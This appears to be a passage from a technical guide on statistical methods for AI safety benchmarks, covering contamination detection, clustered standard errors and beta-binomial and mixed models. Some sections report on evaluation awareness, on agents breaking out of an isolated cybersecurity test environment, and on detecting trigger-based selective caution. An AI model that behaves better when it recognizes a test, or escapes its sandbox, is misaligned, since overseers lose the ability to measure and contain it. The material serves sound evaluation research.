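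4. Subtract this average from the log probability of the published order, which gives one difference per block.
5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

If the model never saw the file, the differences should average about zero. A small p-value means that differences this large would rarely occur by chance if the model had never seen the file.

A simpler version compares the whole file with m shuffled copies. Its p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1), where k is the number of copies with a higher log probability than the original. With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/101, however much higher the original's log probability is. For one dataset, the block version gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which the simpler version could reach only with tens of billions of shuffles.

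To check that the test works, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more. It missed all three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In further experiments, the detection threshold was around four copies, though the test detected some sets with only two.

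The researchers also tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on the science questions of ARC-Easy, with a p-value of 0.001. If all the models were clean, about 30 tests would still have around a 3% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. Oren and colleagues treat this result as borderline and don't claim it proves anything about Mistral.

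### What the ordering test assumes and misses

The test needs access to log probabilities, which not every company provides. It also assumes that the published order is arbitrary. The refusal benchmark with 40 templates would violate this assumption if its file listed the ten fillings of each template together. A block of 20 items would then contain two templates, and text that finishes one template before starting the next is easier to predict than text that mixes them. A model that had never seen the file could still assign a higher probability to the published order, and the test would wrongly indicate contamination.

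Oren and colleagues suspected this kind of problem in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and left those files out. They also ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers and couldn't have seen the benchmarks, to check that the test didn't flag it. They ask benchmark developers to shuffle their files before publication and to say that they did.

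Later work applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and got more positive results. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used a strict threshold of 0.001 and reported contamination by PAWS-X, XCOPA, XQUAD and XRISAWOZ in the 7B instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. These results call for some caution because a model could assign a higher probability to a benchmark's natural order without having seen the benchmark. XQUAD, for instance, keeps questions about the same passage together. But the Gemma base model should also assign a higher probability to that order, and it showed no contamination, so question order probably isn't the whole explanation.

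A negative result does not show that the model never saw the items, because the test checks for word-for-word copies of the file in its published order. It can miss a paraphrase, a translation, a file that the developer shuffled before training, or the items' source documents. It might also have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, because a model that practises on puzzles one at a time has little opportunity to learn their order. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the access available, not as evidence that the training data were clean.

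A positive result shows that the model probably trained on the file, but it doesn't estimate c, f(seen) or f(unseen). Evaluators need to test the model on new requests to estimate its failure rate on them.

### Public prompts compared with new ones

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) is a recent comparison of old and new safety prompts. It replaces the public prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, with newly generated ones. Naphade ran 14 models on English prompts from both versions and had the same language model judge the answers, with 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. These models show how much the change varied:

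| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |

The average drop across all 14 models was 0.06. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions, but on the new benchmark their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

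The drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 may be only partly due to training on the 2024 prompts, because the new prompts are also harder by design. The generator removed words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical", made the requests more realistic and added appeals to authority to some of them. Llama 3 8B provides a rough check, because Meta released it in April 2024, before the AIR-BENCH 2024 prompts were published. It can't have trained on them, yet its score also fell, though by less (0.09), so contamination isn't needed to explain a drop of that size.

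The gaps are much wider in Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests for a chatbot. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. A Granite Guardian model had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

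These numbers exaggerate the effect of exposure even more. Young wrote the new prompts to hide harmful requests behind professional language, such as a supposed security audit, while many of the public ones were openly harmful. The public prompts also included several hundred harmless ones, which most of the models usually allowed, but only ten of the new prompts were harmless. The prompt counts for the separate sources add to 1,545, although the stated total is 1,445. Young accepts that the gap in scores doesn't prove contamination. The study shows that a guardrail's score on public prompts can be a very poor guide to its score on disguised ones.

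Both comparisons change the difficulty of the prompts as well as their novelty. A cleaner design draws the public and private items from the same pool. For its safety benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from one pool (*AILuminate*, 2025). Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other confidential for official grading. It also holds prompts in reserve to rotate in and look for signs of overfitting.

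The random draw makes the two sets exchangeable until someone trains on the practice set. If a model later fails less often on the practice prompts, the difference must come from exposure or chance. Chance contributes little with sets this large. At a failure rate of 2%, the difference between the two observed rates would have a standard error of about 0.18 points if outcomes were independent, and somewhat more if prompts share templates.

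Even this design can underestimate the effect of exposure. Training on the practice prompts may also lower failures on the confidential ones, as happened with the unseen halves in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments. The two sets may then have similar failure rates, both lower than the rate on requests from outside the pool.

### Keeping the test set secret

A sequestered test set is one that developers can't access. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme of such tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Organizations submit original datasets that no one else can access, each with a task to perform on it, and developers submit models for testing. NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. Its road map (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and hundreds of tests in the programme's full form. The first three tasks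 involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet measure whether models refuse harmful requests.

Keeping test items secret keeps f(seen) out of the result, but it doesn't determine which population the items represent. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on its tasks to resemble results on new data and tasks. NIST hopes some generalization will be possible once the programme has many datasets.

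Secrecy also prevents only direct training on the items. Angulo and colleagues distinguish four other ways that answers can reach a model. The model may have trained on the document from which someone wrote the item, on reports of an event that the item asks it to predict, or on many items with the same pattern. It may also find the answer during the test. For example, a private genomics benchmark built from published case reports is compromised from the start if the model has trained on those reports.

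Agents are the biggest problem here because they can look for answers. Some find them in a project's version history or on the web, and network isolation blocks only the web searches. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to check in every run whether agents could find the answers, because a benchmark's author can't rule this out in advance.

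### Models that recognize a test

A new and secret item can still look like a test, and a model that recognizes it as one may behave better than it would with a real user. The observed failure rate is then a mixture of the rates on recognized and unrecognized items, and it differs from the rate in deployment if the model recognizes tests more often than it mistakes real requests for them. Recognition is hard to measure because models don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of mentioning being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In the paper's own measurements, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning described the prompt as an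 evaluation in 29.5% of cases on a set of jailbreak prompts, 14.0% on HarmBench and 0.5% on AgentHarm, but also in 9.5% of real user conversations. Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated recognition had little effect on open-weight models and another in which it raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5. It also cites an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though the models never mentioned being tested. A developer could therefore remove every benchmark item from the training data and still have a model that fails less often on tests than in use.

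## Testing for dependence in benchmark results

Evaluators can sometimes detect dependence among outcomes, but only if they recorded another attribute of each one, such as its template, author, date or place in the run order.

### What outcomes can rule out

If the 400 outcomes of the refusal benchmark are exchangeable, every arrangement of the eight failures is equally probable. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ arrangements, so an arrangement's low probability alone is no reason for suspicion. An arrangement counts against exchangeability when another explanation fits it much better. For example, five failures in one template are suspicious because shared wording would explain them, but this pattern can be detected only if the outcomes are labelled by template.

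A test for dependence can give strong evidence against exchangeability, but passing it doesn't prove that the results are exchangeable. For example, failures spread evenly over templates may still be concentrated in one author's items. If a single author wrote the whole benchmark, no test of the results can detect that author's effect.

Evaluators should choose the grouping before they look at the results. Someone who tries 20 irrelevant groupings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of groupings tried.

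### Shuffling failures among templates

A permutation test compares the observed arrangement with random ones:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the number of templates with at least one failure.
2. Keep the template labels fixed and shuffle the 400 outcomes among the items.
3. Compute the statistic again, and repeat many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that are at least as extreme as the real results. This share is the p-value.

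A random shuffle spreads the eight failures across about 7.4 templates on average. They land in eight templates 51% of the time, seven 39%, six about 10%, and five or fewer 0.9%.

All eight real failures were in two templates. Ten thousand shuffles would almost certainly include no result that extreme, but here we can count the arrangements exactly. About 98 million put all eight failures in one or two templates, which gives a p-value of 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. The result would remain significant after correcting for any realistic number of groupings.

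The test assumes only that the outcomes are exchangeable, not that they are independent, so a tiny p-value is direct evidence against exchangeability across the 400 items. The p-value doesn't measure how strong the clustering is, and the estimate of 0.348 for the intracluster correlation is as uncertain as before. It also doesn't prove that the wording caused the failures. If each template also came from a different web page, the pages could have caused them instead.

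When groupings overlap, evaluators can shuffle outcomes within one grouping to test the other. Suppose five authors each wrote two fillings for every template, and the only failures are five in one template and three in another. Shuffling outcomes within templates preserves those counts, so any remaining pattern must come from the authors or from chance. But eight failures are too few for this test to detect much. Even if one author's four fillings for those two templates all failed, shuffling would give some author four failures 7% of the time.

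### Testing for overdispersion

Counting templates ignores how many failures each one has. An overdispersion test uses those counts. Let y_g be the number of failures in template g, m the number of items per template and p̂ the observed failure rate over the whole benchmark. Pearson's statistic adds up the squared surprises:

X² = Σ (y_g − m p̂)² / [m p̂ (1 − p̂)]

If 40 templates share one failure rate, X² should be about 39. On the refusal benchmark, where the expected count is 0.2 failures per template, X² is 165.3. The template with five failures contributes 117.6, the one with three contributes 40.0, and the other 38 together contribute 7.8. The total is 4.2 times its expected value, close to the design effect of about 4.1, which measures the same excess variation.

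Shuffling the outcomes gives the correct p-value for X², 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. The chi-squared distribution, which textbooks use to convert X² to a p-value, gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, more than two billion times smaller. This approximation fails here because it requires several expected failures per template, and there are only 0.2. Both p-values lead to the same conclusion in this case, but they might not if the evidence were weaker.

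A value of X² far below 39 would also be a problem, because it would mean that failures were spread more evenly than chance would typically produce. We can't detect such evenness in the refusal benchmark, because with eight failures the lowest possible value is 32.7, and random shuffles produce it about half the time.

### Testing for drift

A drift test groups runs by their order. The simplest version compares the number of failures in the first 200 runs with the number in the last 200. If seven of the eight failures came in one half, the p-value would be 6.8%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. All eight in one half would give 0.7%. If an update halfway through the runs made the model five times as likely to fail, each failure would have a five in six chance of being in the second half. All eight would be there only about 23% of the time, so the test would usually miss the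 change.

The items have to run in random order. If they ran one template at a time, a template with five failures would look like a sudden change in the model. When evaluators run every item repeatedly, they can shuffle outcomes within each item so that differences between items don't cause false alarms. If they don't know when a change might have happened, they can try every split point and use the largest difference, as long as they do the same for every shuffled copy.

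Drift also matters between evaluations. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent the same items again to 16 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve their models. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, one endpoint's graded results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The researchers expected resampling alone to change only 2.0%, and concluded that the model's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same.

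That may well be right, but the 2.0% makes the change look clearer than it is. In the same study, the median endpoint's results differed between repeated collections on 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, which used a more stable grader. An evaluator who tests for drift needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and this can depend heavily on the grader.

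### How little a few failures can show

The clustering in the refusal benchmark is extreme enough to detect from just eight failures. Suppose instead that only 12 of the 40 templates can produce failures, and that every item in those 12 is equally likely to fail. At an overall failure rate of 2%, the intracluster correlation is about 0.05 and the design effect is 1.4, so the naive standard error is about 16% too small.

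The overdispersion test depends on the number of pairs of failures that share a template. With a 5% threshold, it would perform as follows:

| Failures in 400 items | Pairs needed to reject | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.8% | 31% |
| 16 | 7 | 2.2% | 86% |

Testing for clustering requires at least two failures. The test detects it less often with four failures than with two, because four random failures include a same-template pair 13% of the time, so one pair is no longer enough to reject independence. Counting the affected templates is even less sensitive, and would detect the clustering only 23% of the time with eight failures.

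Rare but severe clusters are a worse problem because a benchmark may not include any of them. Suppose one template in a hundred makes the model fail half the time and the others never make it fail. The population failure rate is 0.5%, the intracluster correlation is about 0.5, and the design effect with ten fillings per template is 5.5. A benchmark with 40 templates has a 67% chance of including no such template, in which case the model passes every item and no test on its outcomes can detect the clustering. If the benchmark does include one, the test will almost certainly detect it.

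An evaluator with few failures shouldn't go back to the naive standard error just because a test found no clustering. If the items came from templates, that is already a good reason to treat them as clusters.

### Residual correlation

One model may produce eight failures, but a hundred models can produce hundreds. To look for related items in results from many models, researchers use item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that includes the Rasch model. A common version gives the probability that model i passes item j as

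P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)])

Here θᵢ is the model's overall ability (on a refusal benchmark, its tendency to refuse), bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.

The residual is the outcome minus its predicted value. If the fitted formula gives a model a 10% chance of failing an item, the residual is 0.9 when it fails and −0.1 when it passes. Researchers correlate the residuals of two items across all the models. If ability and difficulty account for everything the items have in common, the correlation should be close to zero. The residuals for two requests for film dialogue might correlate positively, because models that are lenient about fiction fail both more often than their overall ability predicts.

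*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looks for such correlations in the results of 4,287 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, but not safety. The researchers drew 400 random sets of items and fitted six structures to them, ranging from a single ability to one general ability plus correlated abilities for each benchmark. Some pairs of items remained correlated even under the best-fitting structures.

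They also shuffled the labels that assigned items to benchmarks. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, their preferred structure scored 0.84 with the correct labels and 0.80 with shuffled ones. Much of its good fit therefore came from its flexibility, and benchmark membership explains only part of what items have in common.

A residual correlation between two items is not enough to identify its cause. The items might be near-copies, or both might require an answer format that some models handle badly. Many of the 4,287 models are modified or merged versions of the same few base models, so they are not independent, and a quirk of one popular base model can appear hundreds of times.

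Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, also found that a formula with several abilities predicted results better than one with a single ability, in this case on a safety benchmark. They hid a fifth of the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items and tried to predict them. The best formula with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. Using separate but correlated abilities for direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

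Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 versus 0.293). Those items could have explained the second ability, because whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it memorized the lyric. Stewart and colleagues also wanted to study three other safety datasets, but the models passed 92% to 94% of those items on average, which left too little variation to analyse, even with many models.

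With fewer models, estimates of residual correlation can be very noisy. An informal analysis of Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, used 70 models and about 1,000 problems. Three ways of estimating the average residual correlation gave 0.0019, 0.0013 and 0.0008. These small differences matter because they limit the effective sample size to about 520, 750 and 1,260 problems, respectively, however many problems the benchmark contains. With random subsets of 200 problems, the estimate was 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010.

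The correlation is difficult to measure partly because the method biases it downward. Researchers estimate each model's ability from the same outcomes, so the residuals tend to balance out, which pushes their average correlation below zero by about 1/(n − 1) for n items. With 1,000 problems, the bias is about 0.001, roughly as large as the correlation they are trying to measure.

### Correlation across models and dependence within one

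Even a precise correlation across models doesn't show that one model's outcomes are dependent. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that separates the two. If Xⱼ and Xₖ are a model's outcomes on two items, and pⱼ and pₖ are its probabilities of passing them, then across models

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ, pₖ) + E[Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ | θ)]

The second term is zero if each model's outcomes are independent given its ability. The first term is usually still positive, because more able models do better on both items.

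Suppose half of all models fail each item with probability 2% and the other half with probability 40%, and each model's failures are independent across items. The naive standard error is then correct for each model separately, even though any two items have a correlation of 0.22 across models. An evaluator who mistook this for the intracluster correlation and treated 400 items as one cluster would calculate a design effect of 88 and an effective sample size below five.

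The same distinction applies to whole benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. SORRY-Bench therefore adds little to HarmBench for ranking models by how strictly they refuse. But its items may still make the estimate of one model's failure rate more precise, because a high correlation across models doesn't mean that one model's failures on the two benchmarks are correlated.

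Residual correlations are more relevant because they remove the effect of overall ability, but they still describe differences between models. If some models are lenient about fiction and others are strict, film-dialogue items will have correlated residuals, even though a model that treats fiction like everything else may show no clustering on those items. An average over 192 models would also hide any weakness that only one model has, such as one caused by safety training that left out requests for code.

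These correlations are most useful for suggesting groupings. If film-dialogue items tend to pass or fail together in other models, an evaluator can label them as a group and run a permutation test on the new model's outcomes. The p-value is valid because the evaluator chose the group without using those outcomes.

Results from other models can also show when one model fails on unexpected items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is given its ability and the items' difficulties. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern even if its total score is ordinary.

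To test this, the researchers told models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every HarmBench item, some only for the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the test flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It flagged only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, because a model that is more careful throughout looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these cases.

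This partly checks whether a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. It requires that the model recognize only some of the items, or that there be an earlier estimate from when the model wasn't being unusually careful. Models that change their behaviour without being told to may also do so more subtly than these did.

### New authors and new templates

All of these tests use items already on the list or other models' results on them. To find out whether the listed items are exchangeable with unlisted ones, evaluators have to collect some unlisted ones. The most informative check is to ask people who didn't work on the benchmark to write new items from new templates, then compare the failure rates on the new and listed items.

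The new authors should write their items without seeing the old ones. Evaluators should run old and new items in a mixed random order, with the same model version and grader. They can then use a permutation test that shuffles whole templates, not individual items, between the old and new sets. Splitting the existing items into random halves is no substitute for new items by new authors, because both halves contain the same authors' work and usually the same templates.

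Even this check has little power when failures are rare. The refusal benchmark's estimate is 2%, with a clustered standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If a new set also has 40 templates with ten fillings each, the same intracluster correlation and a failure rate of 6%, its standard error is 2.4 points. The difference of four points then has a standard error of 2.8 points and an approximate 95% interval from −1.5 to 9.5, so a failure rate three times as high could easily be due to chance.

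Writing 400 new templates with one filling each would narrow the interval to between about 0.4 and 7.6 points, which just excludes zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the old benchmark's 40 templates, and adding new items cannot remove it. Evaluators should report the interval for the difference, because "no significant difference" could mean that the two rates are nearly equal or that the new one is several times higher.

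If the rates clearly differ, the old items are not exchangeable with the new ones, but the cause could be the authors, the templates or the old items' presence in the training data. A second new set, with new templates by the original authors, helps separate these explanations. If the second set's failure rate matches the old one while the outside authors' items have a higher rate, the difference in authors is the likely cause. If both new sets have higher failure rates than the old items, the evaluators should suspect the old templates or contamination.

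## Estimating a failure rate from clustered items

When benchmark items share templates, evaluators can still estimate the average failure rate over the population if they assume partial exchangeability, which gives each template its own failure rate.

### Exchangeable items within exchangeable templates

Treating the refusal benchmark as partially exchangeable means judging that the joint probability of the outcomes stays the same if we reorder the ten outcomes within a template, or swap all the outcomes of one template with all those of another. Moving a single outcome to a different template may change the joint probability.

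De Finetti's theorem then applies twice. Within template g, the outcomes behave like independent draws at that template's own failure rate, θ_g. The 40 template rates are also exchangeable, so they behave like independent draws from an unknown distribution F. If y_g of the m items in template g fail, the probability of the whole list of outcomes, given F, is

∏ ∫ θ^(y_g) (1 − θ)^(m − y_g) dF(θ)

where ∏ means multiplying over the templates. The population failure rate μ is the mean of F. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which all templates have the same rate.

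This judgement can also fail, for instance if evaluators know that half the templates ask about fraud and half about weapons. They can then apply Lindley's remedy again by judging exchangeability within each topic, estimating a failure rate for each and combining the estimates.

### The clustered standard error

The simplest method makes no assumption about the shape of F. For each template, take the number of failures minus the number expected at the overall rate, and square the difference. Then add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items:

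SE = √[Σ (y_g − m p̂)²] / n

Miller writes this as the naive variance plus the product of deviations for each pair of items in the same cluster, which gives almost the same number.

On the refusal benchmark, p̂ is 2%, so the expected number of failures per template is 0.2. The template with five failures contributes 4.8², or 23.04, to the sum of squared deviations. The one with three contributes 7.84, and the other 38 contribute 0.04 each, or 1.52 in total. The sum is 32.4, so the clustered standard error is √32.4 / 400, or 1.42%. Treating every item as its own cluster gives a sum of 7.84 and the naive standard error of 0.70%.

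The formula works even when clusters differ in size and in how strongly their outcomes are correlated. It requires only that the clusters are drawn independently and that there are enough of them.

In 2024, Miller published both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

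| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, while RACE-H's 3,498 gave about as much as 2,900. RACE-H was therefore much more informative per question, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. These ratios are for models from 2024 and could be quite different for a newer model on the same questions.

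Another way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which simulates new benchmarks by drawing from the old one with replacement. The Python library *evalci* draws whole clusters, so related items stay together. On the refusal benchmark, 13% of the simulated benchmarks would include neither of the templates with failures. The middle 95% of the simulated failure rates runs from 0% to about 5.3%. The lower end can't be right, because the model failed eight times.

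### Why the clustered formula needs many clusters

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With the clustered standard error, this gives −0.8% to 4.8%, which includes impossible negative rates. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent quantities are approximately normal. But here there are only 40 independent templates, and 38 of them have no failures.

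The formula is unreliable with very few clusters because it measures each cluster's deviation from an average that includes that cluster. With only one cluster, the deviation is zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero, even though the evaluators know nothing about other clusters. With five clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average 20% too small, and it is very noisy because it depends on only five numbers. Statisticians correct the bias by multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and account for the noise by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution.

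That correction makes little difference with 40 templates, but the interval can still be unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose that 5% of the templates in the population sometimes produce failures, and each filling of those templates fails 40% of the time. The population failure rate is then 2%. If evaluators draw 40 templates with ten fillings each, the 95% interval from the clustered standard error contains the true rate only about 82% of the time, because estimates that are too low tend to come with standard errors that are too small. In 13% of such benchmarks, no failing template is drawn, and both the estimate and its standard error are zero. Most of the other misses occur when one failing template is drawn and it fails only once or twice.

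Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often intervals contain the true rate (their coverage). For each kind of evaluation, they simulated 80,000 datasets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, neither the naive nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage on small datasets, and the bootstrap also did poorly. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had about the right coverage at every size.

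### The beta-binomial model

In the beta-binomial model, F is a beta distribution:

θ_g ~ Beta(a, b)

y_g ~ Binomial(m, θ_g)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". Nobody observes θ_g, so the model averages over its possible values, which gives the probability of y failures in a template with m items:

P(y) = C(m, y) × B(y + a, m − y + b) / B(a, b)

C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the m items fail, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. The population failure rate is a/(a + b), and the intracluster correlation is 1/(a + b + 1).

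To fit the model by maximum likelihood, evaluators choose the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. On the refusal benchmark, where 38 templates had no failures, one had three and one had five, the best values are a = 0.019 and b = 1.13. They give a failure rate of about 1.7% and an intracluster correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.35 from the pair counts. The fitted failure rate is below the observed 2% because the fitted beta distribution implies an average of 3.3 failures in templates with any failures, while the two observed templates averaged four. At the fitted values, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.5 percentage points, close to the clustered standard error.

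The model also gives the probability that the next item fails, which depends on the item's template. For an eleventh filling of an existing template, this probability is (a + y)/(a + b + m), which is 45% for the template with five failures, 27% for the one with three and 0.2% for each of the others. For a filling of a new template, it is 1.7%. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each template's prediction combines its own results with those of the other templates.

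Maximum likelihood gives only the best-fitting values of a and b, while Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian version accounts for uncertainty in them. It puts a uniform prior on the overall rate and an exponential prior with mean 1 on a + b. Their code draws 10,000 pairs from these priors and weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair. It then resamples the pairs using those weights and takes the middle 95% of the rates. The slowest calculation in their tests took 200 milliseconds.

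With these priors, the interval for the refusal benchmark runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The upper end is much higher than with the other methods because two failing templates are weak evidence of how many others in the population fail.

The upper limit also depends on the prior. A uniform prior has a mean of 50%, which is a strange expectation for a model trained to refuse harmful requests. A Beta(1, 19) prior, whose mean is 5%, lowers the upper limit to about 6.6%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because the benchmark results then determine the error bars, and because people can always dispute a more specific prior. For a safety claim, the uniform prior is also the more cautious choice here because it gives a higher upper limit.

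Anyone who uses the exponential prior on a + b has almost ruled out weak clustering before seeing any data. An intracluster correlation below 0.1 requires a + b to be above 9, and the prior gives that a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Bowyer and colleagues also drew their simulated datasets from these same priors, which favours their method. It still did well when the overall rate came from other distributions or was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% correct, but the checks with fixed rates kept the same distribution for the strength of clustering. The simulations are good evidence against using the clustered standard error on small benchmarks, but weaker evidence that these priors suit a benchmark with weakly related items and a failure rate of 1%.

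### Mixed models

The beta-binomial model has one level of clusters. Mixed models can handle several, such as templates and authors that overlap. They work with log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value, whereas a probability p has to stay between 0 and 1. A simple mixed model for the refusal benchmark is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β + u(template) + w(author)

Here β is the overall level, and u and w are adjustments for the item's template and author. Evaluators usually assume each kind of adjustment follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and they estimate how widely it varies.

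According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced Keller and colleagues' work, a well-specified mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which a mixed model provides some ways to check.

A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question. Evaluators would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from reruns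 on the logic task.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI's framework, is a Bayesian version of the same idea. It treats evaluation data as a hierarchy in which repeated answers belong to items, items to subdomains and subdomains to domains. It estimates all the levels together and gives each one an interval. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that the true rate is above a safety threshold. This is useful near the threshold. If a developer treats 25% on a dangerous-capability test as the point for concern, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% call for nearly the same response.

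In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning items. Luettgau and colleagues' overall estimate is midway between the two domains, near 66%. They consider the pooled average an overestimate, but the two figures measure different things. The pooled average describes a typical item on this list, while their estimate gives coding and reasoning equal weight. Evaluators have to decide which they want before choosing a method.

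In this example, the prior for the spread between domains makes a standard deviation above 0.2 on the log-odds scale improbable, yet the two domains turned out to be about 1.8 apart. Thousands of items easily override this prior, but with only ten per domain it would have pulled the two estimates strongly together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend first simulating data from the priors to check whether they imply plausible results.

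Log-odds can also mislead people who convert them back to percentages. Suppose one template has a failure rate of 0.1% and another 10%. Their average is 5.05%, but averaging their log-odds and converting the result gives only 1.04%. An evaluator who reported 1.04% as the population failure rate would make the AI model look about five times safer than it is. Converting each template's log-odds to a rate before averaging avoids this error.

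*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a mixed model agrees with Miller's clustered standard error if every pair of items in the same cluster has the same covariance and this covariance is the same in every cluster. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, the two can differ. Miller's formula still estimates the right variance because it uses the observed deviations directly, whereas the mixed model replaces the different covariances with one compromise value.

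When Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to weakly clustered pass/fail data, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero, which silently reduced the analysis to one without clusters. Yet with simulated data from 250 clusters, Miller's formula gave standard errors that averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on the strength of clustering and the cluster size.

### Choosing a method for the refusal benchmark

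The same eight failures give quite different 95% intervals:

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Naive standard error | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| Clustered standard error | −0.8% to 4.8% |
| Bootstrap of whole templates | 0% to 5.3% |
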